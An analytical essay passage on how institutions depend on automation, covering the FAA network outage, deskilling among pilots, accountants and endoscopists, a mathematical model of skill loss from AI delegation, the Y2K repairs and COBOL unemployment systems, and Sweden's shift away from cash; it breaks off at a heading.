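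It is also unclear whether the work at El Dorado belonged to the new programme. The FAA called it routine maintenance of the existing network, according to Gulf News' *US flight shutdown*, but GAO counts the replacement of copper lines as progress on the first phase. Better-funded modernisation might have made the work unnecessary if it was maintenance, but if it was part of the modernisation, more money would have paid for more installations of the same kind, and sooner.

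Weak supervision seems a better explanation for how far the failure spread and how long it lasted. At major facilities, the FAA usually does such work at night, but this crew worked on a busy Friday afternoon because officials assumed a remote site could have little effect on national traffic. Duffy also said that L3Harris had inadequate equipment for monitoring the network, and an FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado hours after it began.

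The FAA had an earlier warning in November 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic and caused hundreds of delays and cancellations. An FAA report found that a system meant to alert engineers to overloaded routers had failed. If that report counts as good evidence of the problem, the adaptation lag has reached 17 years, and fixing the alert system, one part of the remedy, needed far less money than a new network.

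Replacing the system would be technically difficult even with ample funds and good supervision, because the FAA cannot stop flights for a year to rebuild. Supervision can still limit the damage, for example by keeping new routers at each site off live traffic until they have passed tests there. A master schedule would also help, and it would cost little compared with the equipment.

### Stopping departures and changing the contractor

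The ground stop worked as a safety fallback because aircraft on the ground do not need to be kept apart, and those already flying land within hours. Controllers use the same method on a smaller scale. During the Dallas failure, a controller in the Love Field tower who had lost radar and telephones said he would not let anyone depart until a system was in place, according to Erie News Now's *Flights stopped as radar and communication outages hit air traffic controllers*. During the Newark failures, the FAA proposed a partial cut in traffic, from more than 80 flights an hour to 68.

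But stopping departures was no substitute for the service, because it moved no passengers. It also required some radar and radio to keep working until 3,500 aircraft had landed. Pilots' ability to fly by hand is a separate matter, since it is mainly controllers who keep aircraft apart in busy airspace. The backups had not been fully independent of the main system, because both could lose signals when the shared network became unstable. CBN's *New Details About Newark Airport Snafus* reports an FAA official's testimony that a second line at Newark failed to take over when the first went down in 2025. The agency responded by adding a third, but an extra line helps much less when all the lines carry traffic through routers that can fail together than when someone cuts a cable.

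Replacing the supplier would also be slow. L3Harris's predecessor won the network contract in 2002, for $1.7 billion over 15 years. The FAA has now paid more than $7 billion for work on the network, including $950 million in the 2026 financial year. The FAA has long wanted to replace the network, but the alternative may be several years away, and Bedford told the House committee that work on it was late, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

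Until then, the FAA relies on L3Harris, the company it blames. Duffy told senators that changing contractors could introduce more risk, as MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports. He suggested that the FAA might instead hire another company, such as AT&T, Lumen or Verizon, to oversee L3Harris's work.

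## Working without the machine: pilots, accountants and endoscopists

When the FAA's network failed, the agency could keep aircraft on the ground, but if an autopilot fails in flight, one of the pilots has to fly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the person who takes over may be badly prepared. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that a computer runs while a human operator stands by for emergencies.

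### The operator who stands by

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, including the rare and difficult cases. Because the computer does the ordinary work, the operator no longer gets the practice those cases require. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. After months of only watching, the same person may overshoot, correct too far and make the process oscillate. It is then hard to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or the operator has misjudged a control. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

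Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. An operator taking over also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching a machine is a poor substitute for running it. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the same argument to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. An agent may request permission so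 often that its user stops paying attention.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, relying on skills their successors would have no chance to learn. Medical educators now call this never-skilling. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, distinguish it from losing a skill through disuse and from mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed version of a skill that looks like the real one.

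Her paper describes how people can lose skill but does not measure how much they lose. Researchers have since looked for such losses in several professions, with mixed results.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots fly regularly, but autopilots and flight computers do much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of about 17,800 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off.

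The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. Flying by hand, they usually held their course, height and speed, and on the approach to the airport they did not do significantly worse than with the autopilot. They had more trouble in the busy few minutes when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets.

The pilots had retained the mental skills needed for manual flight less well. The researchers switched off the flight computer and asked them to navigate with radio beacons, which they had all once learned to do but had not practised recently.

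| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without making any of the errors the researchers describe. The others could still work the radio equipment. Their more serious mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what had to happen next, both of which the flight computer normally tracks.

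The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned height. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 followed them until the stall warning went off. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.) Eight pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, and the other eight needed four to 13.

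Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to do worse. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them what they were thinking. The share of thoughts unrelated to the flight correlated with navigation errors (0.56) and with the number of stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots it is hard to rule out that some were less attentive in general.

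Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the study cannot measure how much they had lost. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues describe, tested the same people twice. After four months without flying, their hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculation had deteriorated significantly. The results of the two studies match on which skills fade. Bainbridge expected both knowledge and physical control to decline, and the studies support her more strongly on knowledge.

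The copilot in the NASA test followed orders but gave no advice, so a real crew might catch more of these mistakes. The pilots did well on hand-eye skills, but they had learned those skills thoroughly before they used much automation. Casner and colleagues warn that this result may not hold if airlines change how they train beginners.

### Air France 447 and the training that followed

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The crew lost their airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. The crew never recovered from the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

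The aircraft was flyable when the autopilot disconnected. Holding a steady pitch and engine setting would have kept it safe until the airspeed readings returned, which they did within about a minute. Manual handling was therefore central to the accident. But the French investigators found that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. They may never have had the skill, in which case the accident is an example of never-skilling more than of skill lost through disuse. The crew also had to interpret confusing signals, including a stall warning that stopped when the measured speed became very low and sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

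Regulators responded first with advice. In 2013 the FAA recommended that airlines let pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low, and it addressed the subject again in 2017. A binding American rule, also from 2013, required training in manual flight without reliable airspeed and in recovery from a full stall, and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. Congress had ordered new training in 2010, mainly because of another stall, the crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo in February 2009. Measured to the 2019 deadline, the adaptation lag was about ten years from the two accidents and 36 years from Bainbridge's paper, which had recommended regular practice.

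More training will help only if it covers the right things. In the NASA study, pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had pointed out that no one can simulate an unforeseen fault, so operators need general strategies as well as drills.

### Accountants who lost their software

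A pilot who cannot navigate makes visible mistakes in a simulator. Office workers seldom take such a test, so their skills can fade unnoticed until the software is unavailable.

In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a case study of an organisation that had stopped using its fixed-asset accounting software, and they extended the analysis in 2023. Fixed assets are items such as machines and buildings, whose cost a firm spreads over the years it uses them. The software had taken over much of this work, and its removal revealed that the accountants had lost skills they now needed. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the system was running. The researchers blame a circle of reliance and complacency, in which relying on the software made staff less aware of what it was doing, less likely to maintain their own skills and less careful in checking its results,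 which made them rely on it more.

An invented example shows how such a loss can stay hidden. A firm buys a machine for $60,000 and expects to use it for ten years, so it records a cost of $6,000 a year. After four years the machine is worth $36,000 in the books. If the firm then decides that the machine will last only three more years, the yearly cost rises to $12,000. An accountant with good software only has to enter the new date to get this figure. The accounts look the same whether or not anyone in the office could have worked it out, so correct accounts are no evidence that the staff still understand them.

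In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that skill often doesn't come back after an organisation withdraws an automated system, because the organisation may be short of skilled people, may have lost knowledge that nobody wrote down, and may no longer trust human judgement. He has little direct evidence for this. One of his two main cases is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and he acknowledges that there is no verified account of how its recruiters worked afterwards. The accounting study is unusual because organisations have few reasons to publish what they could not do after withdrawing a system. It shows that hidden deskilling can happen in an office, but a single case can't establish how common it is.

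### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points across 20 randomised trials.

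Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors used to AI assistance performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in November and December 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the AI.

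The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though its true size is uncertain. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was over 27 years.

Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear fall. They found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, although these were too rare for the study to detect a modest difference.

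A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because other things changed over the same months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, and it lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. Workload could also explain the fall. The study includes 795 examinations from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after. The later figure includes examinations done with AI but excludes the first 100 at each centre. If the same doctors were doing many more examinations, they may have been more hurried or tired.

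In comments published in The Hospitalist, the researchers said they were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This might mean that AI affects even the best doctors, or it might only reflect the fact that a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three. A stronger design would also follow similar centres without AI over the same winter. If their rates had fallen by four points as well, AI could account for only two of the six points.

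Another study found the opposite. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial on their work, reports that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors with initial detection rates of at least 25% improved, while those with lower rates did not improve significantly or get worse. Three years is a much better test of lasting change than three months. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and a single centre may have unusually good habits. The editorial suggests that the fall in detection in the Polish study was worst among less experienced doctors, which is hard to reconcile with the experience of the 19 who took part.

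The fall, if it was real, may reflect a change in attention rather than a loss of ability. Doctors who expect a box to appear around each growth may search the screen less actively, and they may carry that habit into the days when the AI is off. Their attention might recover within weeks. Budzyń and colleagues did not take the AI away permanently and measure what happened next, so their study doesn't show how reversible the change was.

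Whether patients benefit overall depends on how often the AI is on. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on, and exposure to it lowers detection by 6.0 points when it is off, total detection rises as long as doctors use AI in more than 43% of examinations. This threshold may be too low, because the trials measured the gain against examinations without AI. If the doctors in those examinations had already become worse, part of the gain only made up for that loss. In the worst case, AI raises detection just 2.1 points above the doctors' original performance and has to be on in 74% of examinations to offset the loss when it is off. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* adds that some studies of ordinary practice have raised doubts about whether AI improves detection as much as the trials suggested.

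### The enrichment paradox

Results from 16 pilots and 19 doctors do not show what happens to a whole society over decades. Park, Kim and Han (2026), electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, tried to answer that question with a mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox*.

Their model follows two quantities. Human capability, $H$, runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full skill), and $D$ is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes according to

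$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) - \beta H D.$$

The first term, learning, grows with the share of tasks people still do themselves, $1-D$, and with the skill they already have, since it is easier to build on some knowledge than on none. With the small number $\varepsilon$ added, people can learn a little even from zero. The last term, forgetting, grows with delegation. The standard settings are $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.03$. With these, people with a skill of 0.8 who delegate 10% of their tasks gain about 0.007 per unit of time and lose about 0.002, so they improve. If they delegate half, they gain 0.004 and lose 0.012.

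People delegate more to AI when it is more capable than they are, and delegation rises faster when others are delegating too. As they delegate, people lose skill, fall further behind the AI and delegate still more. Better AI can therefore leave people much less capable. Park and colleagues call this an "enrichment paradox", a name borrowed from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

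Park and colleagues simulated 100 people using AI and varied the AI's capability, $K$, measured on the same scale as human skill. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when $K$ was below 0.80. It settled at 0.59 when $K$ was 0.85, at 0.16 when $K$ was 0.90 and at 0.05 when $K$ was 0.95. The drop is steepest at a $K$ of about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. They estimate from exam and coding scores that GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

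However, the threshold of 0.85 depends on the skill and habits people are assumed to start with. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated 10% of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 was already better than they were. In another version, without random variation, people began with a skill of 0.95 and delegated 2%, and they kept nearly all their skill at every level of AI capability below 1. A profession with different habits might have a quite different threshold, or none in that range.

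The prediction of slow recovery has a more serious problem. With no skill at all, people learn at a rate of only $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$ per unit of time. Park and colleagues conclude that getting from nothing back to half of full skill would take about 2,000 units of time even with all AI removed, and that a society which had delegated for a decade would need centuries. But learning speeds up as skill returns, and at half of full skill it is about 25 times faster. Solving their equation with $D = 0$ gives

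$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} \approx 92.$$

The figure of 2,000 is 1 divided by the starting rate, which ignores the later increase in that rate. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 units, which the equation produces for people who start with 1% of full skill.

Skill is also lost slowly, and with these settings the loss takes about as long as the recovery. At full delegation, skill falls from 100% to 1% in about 154 units of time, and with AI gone it climbs from 1% to 99% in about 168. The model still contains a trap, mostly because the AI stays available. People with little skill have a strong reason to go back to delegating before they have relearned much.

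The evidence for the model is thin. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate separately to studies of students, endoscopists, users of satellite navigation and pilots. In each case they adjusted one number to match one result, so the model could not have failed to fit. For pilots they used a decline of 38%, which matches the six of 16 who flew the wrong heading in the NASA study, though they cite a different paper. The share of pilots who make one error doesn't measure how much skill the average pilot has lost. For endoscopists they assumed continuous use of AI over 12 weeks, but Budzyń and colleagues describe a system that was off on many days.

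Their broadest test used 102 average school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model accounted for about 95% of the variation with three parameters. This is less impressive than it sounds, because countries with high scores tend to keep them, and fitting a separate straight line for each country did slightly better, though with 30 parameters. Curriculum changes, migration and the pandemic may also have affected scores. None of these data come near the supposed collapse, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that still needs testing.

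### How much practice keeps a skill

As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if managers dismissed that idea, practise in a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic, expensive one. Mitchell and colleagues want companies that use AI agents to adopt similar routines, such as rotating the agents' supervisors and organising work so that supervisors keep their expertise.

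In a simulation by Park and colleagues with AI at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI raised their eventual skill by 92%, from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still less than a third of full skill. A 40% requirement raised it only to 0.53. Frequent breakdowns helped in a similar way, since people had to work by hand while the AI was off. If the model were right, one day a week without AI would be a weak safeguard.

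The Polish study is a more direct test, although its researchers did not design it as one. After AI arrived, doctors did 47% of the 1,382 included examinations without it. That is more than twice the practice a 20% rule would require, and detection still fell. This much practice may have failed to protect the skill, but that seems less likely for someone with 27 years' experience who still does nearly half the normal workload unaided. It seems more likely that something other than deskilling caused much of the fall, or that AI changed how attentively doctors looked without reducing what they were able to see.

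The evidence from pilots suggests that how much practice they need depends on the skill. Well-learned hand-eye skills lasted with little practice, so an occasional session of flying by hand may be enough. Navigation and fault-finding skills faded, but they are also easier to rehearse, since a cheap computer simulator may be enough. An airline that counts only minutes at the controls could therefore be having its pilots practise the skills that need it least.

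### When losing a skill does no harm

Many people would say there is no point in preserving a skill that a machine has made unnecessary. Pocket calculators replaced a lot of mental arithmetic without obvious damage, and people can use the time they save to learn something else. Park and colleagues tested this idea of reusing saved time by giving people two skills. Those who spent all the time they saved on one skill practicing the other ended up slightly more capable overall, but only while AI was good at the first skill and poor at the second.

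The objection is right when a failure does little harm. Bainbridge accepted this for plants that can shut down easily, where she thought an automatic shutdown was the obvious answer and nobody needs to take over. A broken calculator costs a few dollars to replace, and there is usually another one nearby. The harm can also depend on how long the failure lasts. If the six-point fall in Poland was real and permanent, a clinic that loses its AI for a day and does 20 colonoscopies will miss adenomas in about one extra patient, and it could postpone the examinations instead. A clinic that loses the system for a year and does 5,000 will miss them in about 300 more patients.

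Losing the skill is also harmless when another way of doing the task exists and someone has tested it. The fallback may be a second machine, as long as it does not fail for the same reason as the first. The NASA simulator showed two ways a fallback can fail to help. When one altimeter failed, others in the cockpit still worked, but five of the 16 pilots never checked them, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed system failed, every airspeed indicator failed too, so checking the others did not help.

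People's confidence is a poor test of their skill. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students who worked with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. Experienced staff are probably better judges than first-year students, but the accountants and their managers also failed to notice the loss of skill, which a trial run without the system would have revealed.

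Where neither condition holds, keeping the skill is worth paying for if

$$p \times S > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a failure in a given year, $S$ is the harm that skilled staff would prevent and $C$ is the yearly cost of practice. Say the city with automated payroll could keep its clerks in practice for $40,000 a year, and they would save it $2 million if the software failed before payday. Practice then pays if the chance of failure is above 2% a year. If the supplier makes the software more reliable and the chance drops to 1%, a careful treasurer will cancel the drills.

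That decision may be correct, but it relies on an estimate of how likely a rare event is, usually based on a short record and often provided by the supplier. As automation gets more reliable, staff also get less unplanned practice from its failures, so keeping them ready for the next failure costs more. Bainbridge therefore thought the most successful systems might need the largest investment in training. A budget committee will also find that investment hardest to justify for those systems.

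## Two dependencies that were revised: the year 2000 date fault and cash in Sweden

Institutions sometimes act before a dependence does serious harm. In the late 1990s, governments and companies repaired a date fault in computers they could not do without. Since 2021, Swedish law has required large banks to keep providing cash, although most Swedes had almost stopped paying with it. Both cases count against the claim that institutions always respond too late, but each response left part of the problem unsolved.

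### A fault in two digits

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) describes a 104-year-old American who was invited in 1992 to join a class for four-year-olds because her birth year was stored as "88". Subtracting the two-digit years gives an age of $92 - 88 = 4$ instead of $1992 - 1888 = 104$.

Few people live long enough to cause that error, but from 2000 the same fault would affect ordinary business. A loan made in 1999 and due in 2001 would have a term of $01 - 99 = -98$ years instead of two. A bank card valid until "00" would seem to have expired in 1900. Some programs would stop when they met an impossible value, while others would pass the wrong figure to the next system, where it might be harder to notice.

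Two-digit years made sense in the 1960s, when a punched card held 80 characters and computer storage was expensive. Programmers told Columbia Engineering that early computer records copied the cards' layout, even though two extra characters were affordable by then. Later programs kept the two-digit years, partly to exchange data with older ones.

Hardly anyone expected the programs to last. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had written some himself in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Thomas, he reportedly told Congress in 1998 that "it never entered our minds" that they would last more than a few years. He added that he would struggle to follow his own code because it was so poorly documented. The programs were still running because they worked, and the poor documentation made them risky to replace. Organisations brought programmers out of retirement to read them.

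### How organisations repaired it

Some firms started early. By 1996 the New York Stock Exchange had finished its repairs, which took seven years and cost $30 million. But in a British survey in May 1995, 70% of computer managers knew all about the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers, and just 8% of organisations had fully checked their systems.

Auditors helped to change this. By 1997 most British audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve accounts as those of a continuing business without proof that critical systems could handle the new century. This warning was harder for finance directors to ignore than a programmer's memo.

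Most governments joined in late. President Clinton set up a council in February 1998 to coordinate the American effort, and it formed more than 20 working groups for industries such as electricity and banking. Firms feared being sued if they shared information that turned out to be wrong, so in October 1998 Congress limited their liability for statements made in good faith. The United Nations gathered officials from about 120 countries that December, though the head of the American council later guessed that half of them weren't sure why they were there.

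Organisations first had to list their systems and find out which ones used dates. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, records that many had no accurate list. Organisations could then test equipment by setting its clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out.

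A thorough repair rewrote every year with four digits. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule for guessing the century. With a cut-off of 20, for example, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This works until 2020, when the program reads the new year as 1920. Some organisations turned their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

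Nobody agreed on a way to count the cost, and the Senate committee collected estimates that differ widely.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
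| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Some of this money paid for new equipment that organisations would have bought anyway a few years later.

### What failed on 1 January 2000

The committee listed hundreds of faults, though it could not verify each one or be certain that the date had caused it. An American spy satellite system lost some of its capability when a ground station failed. About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, arrived a day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and seven American nuclear plants had minor faults in equipment unrelated to safety. Some repairs caused new faults. A telephone company in Milwaukee had to reprint part of its directory because its updated software had filled the government listings with errors.

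Organisations that could work manually did so when their systems failed. Guam processed several kinds of welfare payment by hand. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and worked manually until engineers had repaired the servers on 19 January. Many organisations abroad had switched to manual operation for the night or kept extra staff on hand. The committee thought these precautions might have prevented further failures.

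### Whether the money was needed

The quiet New Year could mean that the repairs had worked or that most were unnecessary. The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. He had said so in 1999, before anyone knew the result.

His main evidence is the countries and organisations that did little to prepare. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the "millennium bug" was. A semi-official British body advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the New Year. Yet Italy had no serious disruption, and neither did the many small firms and schools that had ignored the problem. He thinks organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke in most systems, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

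Quiggin adds that the signs were good well before the end of 1999. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system reportedly failed in 1999, so he concludes that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because many of the systems that came through 1999 had already been repaired.

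John Koskinen, who chaired the American council, defended the spending. He told the Office of International Information Programs (2000), a US government agency, that developing countries relied less on digital technology and could copy what others had learned. Quiggin accepts the first point for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere.

The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* replies that Italy's government was less active in public but that the country's large companies did not ignore the problem. The Senate committee similarly thought it had underestimated both the influence of multinational firms on their host countries and the repairs made in the last two months of 1999. Italy also had faults. Court computer systems in Naples and Venice failed, and one in Bari erased the previous year's data.

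Cost figures support the reply about shared tools. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body created under the UN with World Bank money, reports that repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. Experts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 because programmers would be scarce, but automated tools reduced it to a few cents. At those prices, repairing a program of 500,000 lines would have cost at least $500,000 in 1996 and perhaps $15,000 at the end. The Center also compiled an index of national spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems, which ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. A fall in price from $1.50 to three cents per line would account for a factor of 50 in that 159-to-one ratio.

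Quiggin asks why Australia should not have waited and borrowed the tools too. A single country could have done so, because others started early and paid for knowledge it could use for free. If every country had waited, there would have been much less to borrow.

People learned about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines, in the same way. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. Tests late in 1999 showed a rate of 0.001%. Thomas cites an official estimate of about 7 billion embedded systems in the world, so the forecast fell from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000. Much of the checking was unnecessary, but people learned that by checking. Kraft tested 832 controllers in its food factories and found that about 80 used dates, of which only three or so would have gone wrong. It could not have known beforehand which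 ones to test.

Fix on failure also depends on having someone free to do the fixing. Thomas points out that software errors were familiar, but this one could hit very many systems at once. If thousands of firms had called for the same programmers in the first week of January, many would have waited a long time. Quiggin answers that the failures would have been spread out, since accounting systems look ahead and many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year in 1999. This argument is good for accounting systems but weaker for a ticket machine or a dispatch server that reads today's date.

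The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years afterwards, Quiggin exempts systems that critically depend on exact timing from "fix on failure", and in the comments he agrees that it was important to fix satellite navigation. The Senate committee called the whole effort justified, but both it and the Center were judging work they had promoted, and Thomas had led the consultancy Deloitte's international business in these repairs. No government seems to have compared the costs and benefits carefully.

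The evidence best supports the view that it was sensible to repair payment systems, hospital laboratories and air traffic control in advance, because they could not stop for a week, but not to check every fax machine. A small firm that could write invoices by hand for a few days could reasonably wait. French reports fit this view. According to the committee's list, more than 15% of the country's small businesses had malfunctions, without any serious disruption to the country.

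### What the repair left in place

Organisations had removed one fault from their old programs, and many had documented those programs for the first time. The US Postal Service and some others replaced their old systems altogether, but many kept theirs.

Windowing left a delayed fault. In January 2020 some systems treated 2020 as 1920, according to a programmer quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?*. New York's parking meters stopped taking credit cards at the same time. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* presents the meters as a notable example of the fault, but the city said only that the payment software had a built-in end date, so the link to the earlier repairs is uncertain.

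A more serious test came two months later. Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance, which pays people part of their lost wages. Every state once ran it on programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) counts 28 states that still did in 2020. Programmers had been extending Wisconsin's program for 50 years, and it had about 8.6 million lines, so it must have been repaired rather than replaced for the date change.

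When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, every state received more claims than ever before. Congress also created new benefits, so states had to change their software quickly. Several states looked for COBOL programmers at once and could not find enough, although some came out of retirement. Fixing software only after it failed would have risked the same kind of shortage in 2000. Wisconsin increased its staff for handling rejected claims from 16 to 140, but in June it was still processing claims from March.

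The old systems even shaped the law. Many in Congress wanted the benefit to replace a larger share of lost wages, but reprogramming the state systems to do that would have taken too long. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week, and the typical recipient received more than their old job had paid.

Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimated the economic cost by comparing card spending in the two groups of states. Spending moved in parallel in February 2020 and hit its low point on the same day in March. It then recovered more slowly in the COBOL states. After he allowed for other differences, it averaged 2.8 percentage points lower there for the rest of the year. From this he roughly estimated that old systems had reduced national output by at least $40 billion. The share of claims paid more than 70 days late was also 2.1 points higher in the COBOL states.

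Gelman, Orlando and Patki (2024), in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption*, found that people waiting for late unemployment benefits reduced their spending by about half of the missing income.

Navarrete's estimate of a $40 billion loss covers April to July 2020. An earlier study he cites found that the $600 supplement raised national spending by $430 billion in those months, so the loss would be about a tenth of that gain. His estimate may be too high because COBOL states leaned Democratic and their residents were more cautious about the virus, which would also have kept them out of shops. He adjusted for this using each state's 2016 vote, but votes are an imperfect measure of caution.

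Navarrete uses COBOL as a sign of an old system, which might also have a poor website and need staff to do more by hand. The language itself may not be to blame, since it can do whatever a modern language can. Before the pandemic, COBOL states had a smaller share of very late claims than other states. A governor looking at the 2019 figures would have seen no reason to pay for a replacement.

### How Sweden stopped using cash

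Sweden, which ranked first in the spending index for date repairs, took up electronic payment unusually early. In a 2010 survey by the Riksbank, the country's central bank, 39% of people had paid cash for their most recent purchase. The figure fell to 15% in 2016, 9% in 2020 and 8% in 2022, and has since stayed at about 10%.

Sweden moved away from cash without a vote in Parliament. Banks found notes expensive to guard, count and transport, so many branches stopped handling them. In December 2012 six large banks launched Swish, a phone app that sends money between accounts instantly, and it replaced cash between friends and at market stalls. The Riksbank closed its regional cash offices and left most cash distribution to the banks. Notes remained legal tender, but Swedish contract law let a shop refuse them by putting up a sign.

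Each of these choices made the next one easier, because much of the cost of handling cash is fixed. Suppose a shop with 10,000 purchases a month pays 4,000 kronor to have its cash collected and counted. That is about one krona per cash purchase if 39% of purchases are in cash, but five kronor if only 8% are. As fewer people use cash, the shop has more reason to refuse it, and its customers then have less reason to carry it, even if none of them wants cash to disappear. This is an example of increasing returns working against the older technology.

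Most people probably gained from the move away from cash, since cards are quick and a shop without cash is less attractive to robbers. Those who lost out were people who could not easily use a card or a phone, such as some older and disabled people, and small firms with nowhere nearby to deposit their takings. Pensioners' groups and a campaign led by Björn Eriksson, a former national police chief, had been protesting for years.

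### Keeping cash available

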